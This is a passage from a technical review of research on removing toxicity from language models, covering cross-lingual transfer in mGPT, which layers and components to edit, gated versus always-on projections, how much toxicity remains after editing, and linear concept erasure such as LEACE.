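| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.07 | 21.59 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.31 | 17.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.27 | 19.93 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.84 | 18.32 |

The inclusion of English among the 17 languages can't explain the result. Even if mGPT's toxicity in English had fallen to zero, the other 16 would average only 4.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to a form of fine-tuning that trained less than 2% of the parameters.

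This is strong evidence that languages share something that affects toxic output, but it may not be a toxic subspace. In the paper's examples, the trained model continues an abusive English prompt as a news report ("according to the release"), and continues the Spanish translation with a report that a president has confirmed some deaths. The non-toxic halves of the training pairs are encyclopedic, so training may have moved the model towards formal prose in every language and reduced abuse as a side effect. Two examples can't establish this, but the mismatch between conversational and encyclopedic text also seems to have affected ProFS, which used pairs from the same collection.

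### Thirty-six neurons in mGPT

Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to neurons that work in many languages. They trained an English toxicity probe on mGPT, took the 100 value vectors closest to it, and kept the 36 whose neurons had a positive average activation while the model continued English prompts. Some of these vectors promote related words in several languages. One in layer 14 promotes sexual terms in languages including English, Spanish, Russian and Italian. Another in layer 13 promotes words such as "propaganda" and "corrupt" and some Russian equivalents.

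Not all of these words are toxic. Another vector in layer 13 mostly promotes ordinary words for women and girls in about a dozen languages, and one in layer 3 promotes words including "Obama", "gender" and "criticism". The vectors are clearly multilingual, but they seem to encode topics common in abuse as much as abuse itself.

When Li and colleagues added a negative offset to the activations of the 36 neurons, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. mGPT has 196,608 such neurons, so this seems to contradict the finding that deleting 500 toxic neurons from GPT-2 Medium achieves little. But an offset doesn't switch a neuron off. Adding an offset γ to each of several neurons in a layer adds

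γ(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

to the layer's output for every token. This is a constant push along fixed directions, like subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 in GPT-2.

The result is therefore better evidence for shared directions than for the importance of these particular neurons. Li and colleagues chose the directions using English data alone, and pushing against them lowered toxicity in the other languages too. Pushing the other way, with a positive offset on only four sexual neurons, made the model continue "I want to" with sexually explicit text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

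The activations provide some evidence that the languages share these neurons. Li and colleagues selected the 36 neurons for being active in English, but before DPO they were active in many of the languages. After DPO, their activations fell in all 17 languages. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing these neurons explains why the training transfers across languages. However, patching toxic neurons reproduced less than a quarter of DPO's effect in each of the four models Yang and colleagues tested. If mGPT is similar, the 36 neurons explain only part of the transfer, and the rest comes from small changes in many other neurons.

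### Where the transfer is weakest

English training reduced toxicity least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues suggest that mGPT's representations of these languages are less aligned with English. To measure alignment, they took 200 toxic prompts in each language and tested how often they could pick out a prompt's English translation from the model's internal representation of the prompt. This accuracy, averaged over all layers, had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, so alignment accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had both the highest accuracy and the largest falls.

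The four languages that benefited least also had the least training data in mGPT, so the effect of alignment is hard to separate from that of the model's general competence in a language. Czech had a poor result even though it uses the Latin alphabet and belongs to the same broad family as English, which suggests that a shared script and family are not enough. The retrieval test also uses representations of whole sentences, which mostly reflect topic, so two languages could match well on topic and still represent toxicity along different directions.

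*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* concludes that safety methods transfer unreliably from English and often do worse in languages with little training data or complex word forms. This fits the pattern in mGPT. The real gap is probably wider than Li and colleagues measured, because they could test only languages that Perspective API supports, which excludes those with the least data.

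A more direct test would estimate a toxic subspace separately in each language, measure the principal angles between them, and remove each one while the model writes in the other languages. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) uses parallel toxic and neutral sentences in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, which could supply the data. But these are pairs of the ParaDetox type, so the profanity confound would affect every language. Subspaces for German and Hindi could overlap only because the model represents their swearwords in similar ways. *Qwen-Scope*'s overlapping toxicity features in related languages may have the same explanation.

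Abuse that depends on local knowledge is the hardest case for the idea that one subspace covers different kinds of toxicity and holds across languages. An insult about caste or a mocking reference to a massacre may contain no offensive word and have no counterpart in English training data. Li and colleagues did not analyse how much of this culture-specific toxicity their training removed. RTP-LX contains both translated prompts and prompts written for a particular culture, so scoring the two groups separately would be a simple way to find out.

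## Where and when should one intervene?

Editing toxicity out of a model requires choosing which layers to change, which component within them, whether to change weights or activations, and whether the edit should act on every token or only some. The best choice depends on both how widely the model shares its toxic directions and how the edit works, so a successful edit in one place is often weak evidence about how the model represents toxicity.

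### Which layers?

If all layers share a toxicity subspace, a projection built from some layers should work in the others, but if each layer has its own subspace, each needs its own projection.

Duan and colleagues varied the layer at which GLOSS starts to project its pooled subspace out of the feed-forward weights. In Qwen3-14B, starting in the earliest layers removed a lot of toxicity but severely worsened perplexity. Starting anywhere from layer 8 to layer 16 still reduced toxicity well and worsened perplexity much less. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed a similar trade-off, and starting too late weakened the effect. The starting layer they chose ranged from layer 6 in Qwen3-8B to layer 20 in Gemma2-9B.

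Starting earlier also means editing more layers, so the experiment can't show how much any single layer contributes. In particular, it doesn't show that toxicity is concentrated in layers 8 to 16.

In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh and colleagues removed their gradient-based subspace from Mistral-7B's residual stream one layer at a time and averaged the results over several strengths β. Removing it at early or middle layers changed toxicity little. Toxicity fell clearly when they removed it at later layers, and most at the last one. The paper is inconsistent about the effect on perplexity. One passage reports perplexity below 10 for every layer and strength, but the appendix describes a sharp rise at higher strengths, worst in the early and middle layers.

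The experiment may have favored the last layer. The method computes its subspace from gradients at the final hidden state, and the paper doesn't mention recomputing it for other layers. If the experiment used the final-layer subspace throughout, its weak effect at earlier layers could mean that toxicity is represented along other directions there.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, by Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, starts from the local view, because the toxicity probes in different layers had low cosine similarities. It spreads the intervention over nine layers, three early, three middle and three late, and fine-tunes the model instead of projecting anything out. The loss is L = L_F + αL_R, where the first term makes the model forget:

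L_F = average over toxic texts x of Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) · wᵢ)².

The sum runs over the nine layers, hᵢ(x) is the hidden state of the text's last token in layer i, and wᵢ is the toxicity probe for that layer. The term is zero when each hidden state is perpendicular to its probe. The second term, L_R, limits changes to the model's hidden states on ordinary text. For every token of a WikiText passage, it adds 1 minus the cosine between the new hidden state and the one in a frozen copy of the original model. A reinforcement-learning procedure adjusts the weight α during training. The final α was 0.41 for Olmo3-7B and 78 for Mistral-7B, so the right balance seems to differ greatly between models.

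Atil and colleagues combine safety and ability in one score by multiplying 1 − toxicity by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.32 to 0.35 in Olmo3, from 0.43 to 0.45 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.32 to 0.34 in Mistral. Mistral had one of the two largest gains in unlearning, so its small rise in the combined score suggests that the training also removed some of its general knowledge.

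The reported 6% to 24% falls in toxicity are probably percentage points. If Llama's general knowledge did not improve, its 1 − toxicity must have risen by about a quarter to produce its reported score. A relative fall of 24% could produce that rise only if toxicity started above 0.5, but the paper's layer ablation shows values of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for this model. Llama's toxicity may therefore have fallen by more than half.

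In the ablation on Llama-3.1-8B, training one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, while training groups of three or more did better on average. Results varied widely among groups of the same size, and the best groups tended to include middle and late layers. This supports training several layers, but it doesn't show that each layer needs a different direction.

The training curves also raise doubts about the mechanism. In Olmo3, the forget loss in the late layers rose sharply, so the hidden states there moved further along the probe directions, yet the model became less toxic. Removing those directions in the late layers therefore can't explain the improvement. The loss uses plain dot products, which also grow with the length of the hidden state, and hidden states usually get longer with depth. This could help explain the high initial losses in late layers, which Atil and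 colleagues take as a sign that toxicity is stronger there.

### Why the best layer depends on the operation

GLOSS works best when it starts at a fairly early layer, Singh and colleagues' method works best at the last layer, and unlearning needs several layers. All three findings could hold in one model with a single shared toxic direction. Suppose such a model has four layers, which on some prompt add 1, 2, 3 and 1 units along that direction.

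| Edit | Toxic component left at the output |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Edit the weights of layer 4 | 6 |
| Edit the weights of layers 3 and 4 | 3 |
| Edit the weights of all four layers | 0 |
| Project the residual stream after layer 2 | 4 |
| Project the residual stream after layer 4 | 0 |

Editing a layer's weights stops that layer from writing along the toxic direction but leaves what other layers write there, so the edit removes more toxicity when it covers more layers. Projecting the direction out of the residual stream erases what earlier layers wrote along it, but later layers can write along it again, so projection removes the most toxicity at the end of the network. Fine-tuning differs from both because changing one layer also changes the input to all later layers, and those layers may restore the toxic component or amplify the change.

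The example leaves out side effects. An early edit changes the input to every later layer, which may be why early edits do so much damage. A last-layer edit can only change which words the model outputs, so its success is poor evidence that earlier layers share a toxic subspace.

The best layer also depends on the behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty and compassion after a system prompt had told them to be dishonest or dismissive. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, honesty peaked when they steered around layer 26 and compassion at layer 29. The model's computation probably determines whether it will admit a mistake well before it generates the words, so a last-layer edit would come too late. A late edit may still reduce toxicity, because much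 of the toxicity in the usual test is swearing, which a model can avoid by using another word.

### Feed-forward or attention?

If all components share one toxicity subspace, the residual stream would be the better place to intervene, since both attention and MLP blocks write to it. If one component is responsible for most of the toxicity, editing only that component should work about as well and do less harm.

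In *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (May 2026), Beniwal and Singh compare the two in five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their weight-editing method, TRNE, looks for layers in which toxic sentences produce larger gradients than neutral ones. The gradients are those of the model's uncertainty about the next token. TRNE then edits the output matrix W of the chosen blocks:

W′ = W − α δkᵀ/‖k‖²,

where k is the average input to W on toxic text, δ is the difference between the toxic and neutral averages, and α is the strength. In TinyLlama, the selected layers were all among the first seven. In Llama-3.2-3B, they were layers 19 to 23. Attention and feed-forward blocks stood out at similar depths within each model. An engineer therefore can't assume that the right layers for one model will be right for another, though a gradient of uncertainty may also pick up differences that have nothing to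 do with abuse.

According to the safety classifier PolyGuard, editing feed-forward blocks lowered the share of unsafe outputs by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing attention raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points, respectively. Beniwal and Singh suggest that feed-forward blocks store toxic associations more directly, and that disrupting attention triggers refusals that the classifier counts against the model.

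A simpler possible explanation is that the attention edit used the wrong coordinates. The vector δ describes inputs to W, but the edit subtracts it from the output. For feed-forward blocks, TRNE first multiplies δ by W to convert it. The published algorithm does this only if the input and output have different sizes, so it skips the conversion for attention matrices with equal sizes, even though the input and output coordinates still differ. The attention edit may therefore have subtracted a more or less arbitrary vector, and the comparison provides little evidence about whether attention is a bad place to intervene. Toxification Reversal, the earlier method that steers attention heads, did reduce toxicity in GPT-2.

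TRNE is also less selective than described. It leaves neutral text unchanged only if that text's activations are perpendicular to k, but toxic and neutral activations usually have a lot in common. If the toxic average is (10, 1) and the neutral average is (10, 0), neutral text receives 100/101, or 99%, of the correction meant for toxic text, so the edit is close to a constant shift.

This may partly explain why strong edits are so destructive. An edit of strength 2 in five feed-forward layers lowered Gemma-2-2B's PolyGuard rate from 28.2% to 24.8% and raised its perplexity only from 29.91 to 30.65. An edit of strength 20 in ten layers raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity from 22 to more than 9,000, and its unsafe rate fell to zero only because the output was incoherent. The same setting raised Gemma's PolyGuard rate by 21 points.

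### When two classifiers disagree

These conclusions depend on the classifier. Beniwal and Singh also scored the outputs with LlamaGuard, which flagged between 0.4% and 4.4% of outputs from the unedited models in their main comparison, while PolyGuard flagged between 28.2% and 44.8%. When TRNE edited attention, the results improved under LlamaGuard but got worse under PolyGuard.

Beniwal and Singh think PolyGuard penalises refusals and evasive answers. That is possible, but its instructions treat refusal and harmfulness as separate questions, so a refusal needn't count as unsafe. Both classifiers also use categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations, none of which clearly covers an ordinary insult. Neither score therefore measures toxicity in the sense used in most other experiments.

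Small differences should also be interpreted with caution. The PolyGuard rate for the same unedited Llama model is 37.8% in one row of the results and 39.8% in another, presumably because the model samples its outputs at random. Changes of three to six points are not much larger than this two-point gap.

### Scoring layers by how much they change

Meow2X, the other method in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, scores each block by the size of the difference between its average activations on toxic and neutral prompts. It then scales down the entire output of the highest-scoring blocks. In Qwen2.5, the highest scores were mostly in early feed-forward blocks. In the later layers, feed-forward blocks scored higher than attention blocks in Phi-2, while the reverse was true in Gemma.

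As with expert neurons, a block with a high score may only be detecting an insult in the prompt. Its score may also be high because its activations are generally large, or because the toxic and neutral prompts differ in topic. Comparing two random halves of the neutral prompts would show how high the scores get without any difference in toxicity.

Meow2X also measures the share of a block's difference that comes from the 10% of its coordinates that change most. Beniwal and Singh take a high share as evidence that a few neurons dominate, but only a share well above 26% would suggest concentration, because the top tenth would account for about that much if the differences were normally distributed around zero.

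The interventions are also hard to assess. The results table for Meow2X lists perplexities but no toxicity rates, and the perplexities for the unedited Gemma on one dataset range from 7.65 to 32.46. To avoid severe damage, the paper recommends adaptive scaling. This method scales down blocks more strongly the more concentrated their differences are, but it raised perplexity from 13.56 to 139.30 when applied to Llama-3.2-3B's feed-forward blocks. The data fit the paper's finding that toxicity is distributed across attention and feed-forward blocks better than its conclusion that toxicity is localized.

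### Weights or activations?

A permanent weight edit would be the better choice if one subspace works for every prompt, because it adds no computation when the model runs. If the right edit depends on the prompt, the engineer has to intervene on activations, because a fixed projection of the weights is the same for every prompt.

At the last layer, the choice makes no difference to an edit that is always on. If W is the output matrix and no normalisation comes in between, then

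W(h − βPh) = (W − βWP)h,

so one can store the edited matrix on the right instead of changing h for every token. Singh and colleagues argue that editing activations is safer, because it leaves anything perpendicular to the subspace untouched. The stored matrix has exactly the same property, and so does EigenShift, which edits the output matrix in this form. In their own comparison on Mistral-7B, EigenShift did worse than their method, with toxicity at 34.60% and perplexity at 11.60. That difference must come from the choice of directions and strength.

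The two kinds of edit differ in earlier layers, because ProFS and GLOSS act only on the feed-forward blocks. An engineer can also combine them. Adding a weak last-layer projection to ProFS lowered toxicity in Mistral-7B from 34.78% to 29.68% but raised perplexity from 8.94 to 9.23. It didn't help in GPT-2 Medium.

Running the projection for every token takes little extra time, about 0.5 milliseconds per token (3%) in Mistral-7B and about 6% in GPT-2 Medium. The stronger reason to intervene on activations is that one can switch the edit on and off.

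### Always, or only when needed?

An intervention that varies with the prompt need not reflect local features, because the direction of a correction is separate from its size. The factor model behind ProFS lets the amount of toxicity vary along fixed directions, so even a perfectly shared direction would need a large correction for some tokens and none for most.

Herbster and colleagues compare three ways of setting the dose. Constant steering is the usual fixed push. Their other two methods first measure the activation's position along a unit direction v, ρ = h · v, and act only if it is on the wrong side of a boundary m. One moves the activation to a fixed target s, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

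h′ = h + (s − ρ)v and h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v,

where α = 1 gives an exact reflection. They place the boundary with a logistic regression that separates good responses from bad ones.

For a toxic direction, the wrong side would be above the boundary. Suppose the boundary along this direction is at 2 and the target is 1, the average for neutral tokens. The table shows where three tokens end up.

| Token | Before | Constant push of 3 | Projecting out | Move to target | Reflect |
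|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mildly abusive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strongly abusive | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The constant push is too strong for the neutral token and too weak for the strongly abusive one. Projecting out the direction adjusts the size of the edit to each token, but it still changes the neutral token because ordinary text rarely averages exactly zero along a direction. The two conditional methods don't change the neutral token. All four edits use the same direction, so better results from the conditional methods wouldn't show that prompts use different directions.

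In experiments on honesty and compassion, all three of Herbster's methods largely restored the desired behaviour. Constant steering lowered performance on MMLU and on two tests of chat quality, even at the settings chosen for the best results. Reflection preserved these abilities best. Moving activations to a target did nearly as well, except in steering Llama towards honesty. There, many activations from neutral prompts were near or below the boundary, so the method "corrected" text that had nothing to do with honesty. The same could happen with toxicity if someone sets the boundary using only abusive and polite sentences and then runs the model on computer code.

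All three methods kept the model honest or compassionate over several turns, but with constant steering it repeated itself most, and its text became less coherent in the ten-turn conversations about compassion. No one seems to have tested reflection on toxicity, so it is uncertain how much of this advantage would carry over.

The closest test for toxicity is the gated last-layer projection in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*. A logistic regression on the last hidden state triggers the projection only if the next token is likely to be toxic. On Mistral-7B, Singh and colleagues compared the gated projection with an always-on version and with a weaker projection in layers 15 to 31.

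| Intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.39% | 7.71 |
| Last layer, always on | 31.39% | 9.19 |
| Layers 15 to 31, always on | 32.73% | 8.49 |
| Last layer, gated | 28.60% | 8.58 |

The gated version does better on both measures than the always-on last-layer projection, but it also uses a larger β, and toxicity in these experiments falls steadily as β rises. The lower toxicity may therefore come entirely from the stronger projection, with the gate only limiting the damage. Running both versions at several values of β would separate the two effects.

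The gate also seems to fire quite often on harmless text. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia articles, where a good detector would rarely intervene, so it should stay close to 7.71. Instead, the gated version raises perplexity by about 60% as much as the always-on version. Either the gate often fires by mistake, or a few strong interventions have a large effect. A more accurate detector could probably reduce the increase further, though one that mainly recognises swearing would miss veiled abuse.

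According to the appendix, the multi-layer version reduces toxicity more than the last-layer version in Mistral, which contradicts the figures above. The difference between 31.39% and 32.73% is too small to justify preferring either version on toxicity alone. However, spreading the projection over several layers raised perplexity less.

If different prompts needed different directions, a gate wouldn't be enough. The intervention would also have to choose a direction, as DAPI does for categories of abuse.

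### The options compared

The three projections by Singh and colleagues in this table share a test setup. The other rows come from different models, prompts, classifiers or behaviours, so their numbers can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | Place | Condition | Reported benefit | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOSS | Feed-forward weights, from an early or middle layer upwards | Always on | Toxicity in Qwen3-14B from 0.469 to 0.214 | Perplexity from 9.67 to 10.14; severe damage if it starts too early |
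| Last-layer projection | Final hidden state | Always on | Toxicity in Mistral-7B from 50.39% to 31.39% | Perplexity from 7.71 to 9.19 |
| Multi-layer projection | Residual stream, layers 15 to 31 | Always on, weaker | Toxicity in Mistral-7B from 50.39% to 32.73% | Perplexity from 7.71 to 8.49 |
| Gated projection | Final hidden state | Only if a classifier predicts a toxic token | Toxicity in Mistral-7B from 50.39% to 28.60% | Perplexity from 7.71 to 8.58; needs a detector |
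| Multi-layer unlearning | Fine-tuning of nine layers | Permanent | Combined score for safety and knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.34 to 0.43 | Needs training; some loss of general knowledge |
| TRNE | Output matrices of selected blocks | Permanent | PolyGuard rate in Gemma-2-2B from 28.2% to 24.8% | Perplexity from 29.91 to 30.65; collapse at high strength |
| Meow2X | Whole output of selected blocks | On during generation | Average toxicity reduction of 25%, according to the paper | Perplexity up to ten times higher in the worst cases |
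| Reflection across a boundary | Residual stream, middle layers | Only for activations on the wrong side | Restores honesty and compassion while largely keeping general ability | Needs a well-placed boundary; no test on toxicity |

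## How much toxicity remains after removal, and what carries it?

GLOSS projects a toxic subspace out of most of a model's feed-forward blocks, but the edited models are usually still about half as toxic as before. This suggests that the subspace doesn't carry all the toxicity, or that the edit doesn't remove the subspace completely. The table shows how much toxicity remains on RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and on the longer English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts (PTP), calculated from Duan and colleagues' scores.

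| Model | RTP, before | RTP, after | Remaining | PTP, before | PTP, after | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.262 | 56% | 0.533 | 0.263 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.253 | 56% | 0.614 | 0.134 | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.214 | 46% | 0.552 | 0.242 | 44% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.283 | 62% | 0.481 | 0.298 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.245 | 57% | 0.643 | 0.161 | 25% |
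| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 | 0.228 | 54% | 0.459 | 0.215 | 47% |

The same edit leaves 56% of Qwen3-8B's toxicity on one set of prompts and 22% on the other, and the gap for Llama-3.1 is similar. The subspace may therefore cover some kinds of prompts better than others. Duan and colleagues also report that GLOSS lowers toxicity under adversarial prompts.

These averages don't show how the remaining toxicity is spread over the prompts. In the paper's 18 printed examples, the unedited continuations score between 0.855 and 0.997 and the edited ones between 0.001 and 0.172. If most scores are this close to 0 or 1, Qwen3-8B would write plainly toxic text on about 300 of the 1,199 RTP prompts after the edit, down from about 540, and almost completely clean text on the rest.

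The share of toxicity that remains can also differ from the share of the toxic component that the edit missed. Suppose a swearword would score 2 below the best ordinary word without the toxic component, which adds 6 to its score. A model that always picks the most likely token will swear. Removing half the component leaves 3, so the swearword still scores 1 higher than the ordinary word and the model still swears. Removing 70% leaves 1.8, which is too little to make the model swear. A model could therefore stay half as toxic as before even if the edit removed much more than half of the component.

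The remaining toxicity could come from toxic directions that the edit leaves in, components that it doesn't touch, features that matter only in some contexts, or a non-linear encoding that no projection can remove. Some of it may also be classifier error.

### Directions that the edit leaves in

Increasing the number of sentence pairs from 500 to 2,000 barely changed toxicity in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, so random sampling error is a poor explanation for the toxicity that remains. Toxic directions that never occur in this kind of pair could still explain some of it.

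GLOSS also deliberately removes only enough principal components to account for 75% or 80% of the variation in its selected toxic directions, so on average up to a quarter of those directions' squared length remains. A value vector that pointed exactly along a typical selected direction could still contribute up to a quarter as much in that direction after the edit. In Qwen3-14B, removing more components lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity.

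The last-layer projection in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* has a similar trade-off. Singh and colleagues removed only half of the component inside their subspace in Mistral-7B, because perplexity rose sharply once the removal strength β reached about 0.7. Researchers stop removing directions when the text gets worse, so the amount of toxicity that remains depends partly on where they chose to stop.

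### What a second edit adds

Components that GLOSS and ProFS don't edit, such as attention blocks, could also carry the remaining toxicity. Singh and colleagues provide some evidence about this by adding their last-layer projection, which acts on the combined output of all components, to models already edited with ProFS or EigenShift.

| Model | First edit | Unedited | After first edit | After both | Fall from second edit | Expected fall |
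|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ProFS | 50.39% | 34.78% | 29.68% | 15% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | EigenShift | 50.39% | 34.60% | 28.30% | 18% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | ProFS | 39.29% | 28.73% | 26.24% | 9% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | EigenShift | 39.29% | 24.64% | 21.24% | 14% | 11% |
| GPT-J-6B | ProFS | 50.89% | 42.33% | 33.99% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-J-6B | EigenShift | 50.89% | 44.82% | 38.41% | 14% | 19% |

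The last two columns show relative reductions in toxicity. The projection lowers toxicity in Mistral-7B by 38% on its own but by only 15% after ProFS. Singh and colleagues used β = 0.5 for the projection alone and 0.2 for the combination, so the smaller reduction isn't good evidence that ProFS had already removed most of what the projection targets.

The last column estimates how much the projection would reduce toxicity in the unedited model at β = 0.2, assuming its effect is proportional to β. For Mistral-7B, this gives 38% × 0.2/0.5, or about 15%. The actual falls are all within about five points of the estimates, so there is no clear sign that the first edit weakens the second. The assumption is rough, and a run of the projection alone at 0.2 would be a better baseline. GPT-2 Medium is uninformative here because the projection barely affects it, with or without another edit.

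Even if the effects don't overlap, the leftover toxicity may still lie along the same directions. Suppose the final hidden state has 10 units along a toxic direction, 4 from the feed-forward blocks that ProFS edits and 6 from everything else. ProFS removes the 4. A projection with β = 0.2 then removes a fifth of the remaining 6, the same proportion it would have removed from the original 10, even though both edits target the same direction. The ProFS results are therefore consistent with a shared direction that several components write to, but also with separate directions that ProFS missed.

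EigenShift gives a somewhat better test of direction, because it also acts at the end of the network. If EigenShift had completely removed the subspace that the projection targets, adding the projection would have had no further effect. But in Mistral-7B, the projection lowered toxicity by another 18%. The two methods must therefore target partly different directions, unless EigenShift only shrank the shared ones. Since both methods select 1,024 directions, the result is weak evidence of how many directions toxicity requires.

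Later layers may also restore what an edit removes. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* suppresses toxicity at several depths partly to make it less likely to re-emerge later in the network, but it does not measure this effect. Projecting GLOSS's subspace out of the attention output matrices and the token embeddings as well could show how much these unedited components contribute. If toxicity fell much further at the same perplexity, they would be carrying a good part of the remaining toxicity along directions that GLOSS already found.

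### Harmless text that scores as toxic

Some of what remains may not be toxicity in the ordinary sense. One prompt in the GLOSS paper quotes a woman describing how a man "shoved his hand". The unedited Llama-3.1 continues with a report of a sexual assault and a lawsuit, which gets a Detoxify score of 0.879 although the text is not itself abusive. After the edit, the model writes that the man went through her wallet, and the score is 0.121. The edit changed the subject of a news report, and this counts as successful detoxification on the test.

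Errors of this kind can make an edit look less effective than it is. If harmless text that the edit doesn't change contributed 0.05 to both of Qwen3-8B's RTP scores, the true scores would fall from 0.402 to 0.203, and 50% would remain instead of 56%. Missed abuse has the opposite effect. If the classifier missed veiled hate that would have added 0.05 to both scores, 60% would remain. Neither error, at this size, would explain most of the remainder.

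Scoring only the first ten tokens can also make an edit look better than it is, because an edit that delayed an insult until the eleventh token would count as a complete success.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Research on concept erasure, which mostly studies attributes such as gender, shows the most that removing directions can achieve. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on the result until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

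After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting whether a word had a male or female association had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still predict the association with 85.0% accuracy, so the information had survived in a non-linear form.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that a single projection, along the difference between the two class averages, protects against linear classifiers about as well as Ravfogel and colleagues' multiple rounds. The number of rounds therefore doesn't support their conclusion that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace.

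*LEACE* (2023) proves why removing one direction can be enough to stop a linear probe from detecting toxicity. A linear probe trained with a convex loss, such as logistic loss, can't beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation for toxic text, μ⁺, equals the average for non-toxic text, μ⁻. A linear probe's average output on a class equals its output at the class average, so by Jensen's inequality its loss is at least as high as if every example sat at its class average. If the two averages are equal, the probe would then give every example the same output, which is a constant guess.

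The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

where μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance matrix and P projects onto the direction of Σ^(−1/2)(μ⁺ − μ⁻). In other words, LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the difference between the averages, and undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary projection along this difference gives the same result if the activations already have zero mean and vary equally and independently in every direction.

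With two labels, toxic and non-toxic, LEACE needs to remove only one direction per layer, however many kinds of toxicity there are. Its success is therefore not evidence that toxicity has a single representation. ProFS and GLOSS lack LEACE's erasure guarantee because their subspaces may not contain the whole difference between the average toxic and non-toxic activations, and because they edit only part of what enters the residual stream.

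Exact erasure can also leave features that are specific to a context. Suppose non-toxic text is always at (0, 0), toxic text about politics is at (3, 1), and toxic text about sex is at (1, 3), with equal numbers of each kind. The toxic average is (2, 2). Projecting out that direction gives

(3, 1) → (1, −1) and (1, 3) → (−1, 1).

The toxic average is now (0, 0), the same as the non-toxic one, so a logistic probe trained on all the text gives every example the same probability. But a probe trained on political text alone would separate toxic from non-toxic perfectly. A non-linear probe could separate them in both contexts by measuring the distance from zero. The model's next feed-forward block could do something similar, with one neuron that responds to (1, −1) and another to (−1, 1).

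In this example, context-specific features and a non-linear encoding are two descriptions of the same leftover information. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a classifier can still recover gender among nurses even when the dataset hides it overall. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in chest X-rays in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. After LEACE, the X-ray embeddings still revealed which patients had a chest tube among those with the same diagnosis. They also note that LEACE's guarantee strictly holds only on the data used to fit the erasure, so new prompts may behave differently.

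Erasing a concept from one layer doesn't keep it out of the others. Early edits change the input to later layers, so *LEACE* fits its edits one layer at a time, in order, using activations that already reflect the earlier edits. GLOSS instead takes all its directions from the unedited model.

With this sequential procedure, *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several language models. LLaMA-7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech. In a separate experiment on single layers of BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. Removing too much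 can therefore mislead researchers about how important a concept is and where the model uses it.

The same procedure would be a good test for toxicity, though no one seems to have published this experiment. Researchers could fit LEACE in every layer to the activations just before toxic and non-toxic tokens, then have the model generate text with the erasure applied. This edits the whole residual stream at each layer, so missed components could not explain any remaining toxicity. If much toxicity remained, that would suggest non-linear or context-specific features, or a difference between the fitting data and the test prompts.

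Stronger erasure is possible in principle. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and uses their gradients to decide what to remove. But *LEACE* conjectures that protecting against every non-linear classifier without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

### Can new probes still find toxicity?

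One way to check for a hidden non-linear encoding is to make a model less toxic and then train new linear probes on it. Wehner and Fritz did this with a version of Gemma-3-1B that had no alignment training. They sampled five of its responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments from the Civil Comments dataset. A toxicity probe scored each response from its average activation at layer 20, and they built DPO pairs with the lowest-scoring response as preferred and the highest-scoring as rejected. For comparison, they built other pairs with an ordinary text classifier and with the average of ten probes.

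Before DPO, the classifier labeled 23% of responses toxic. The table shows the results after DPO. The old probes were trained before DPO and weren't used in it, while the new ones were trained on the model's activations after DPO.

| What judged the pairs | Toxic responses | AUROC of old probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
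| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
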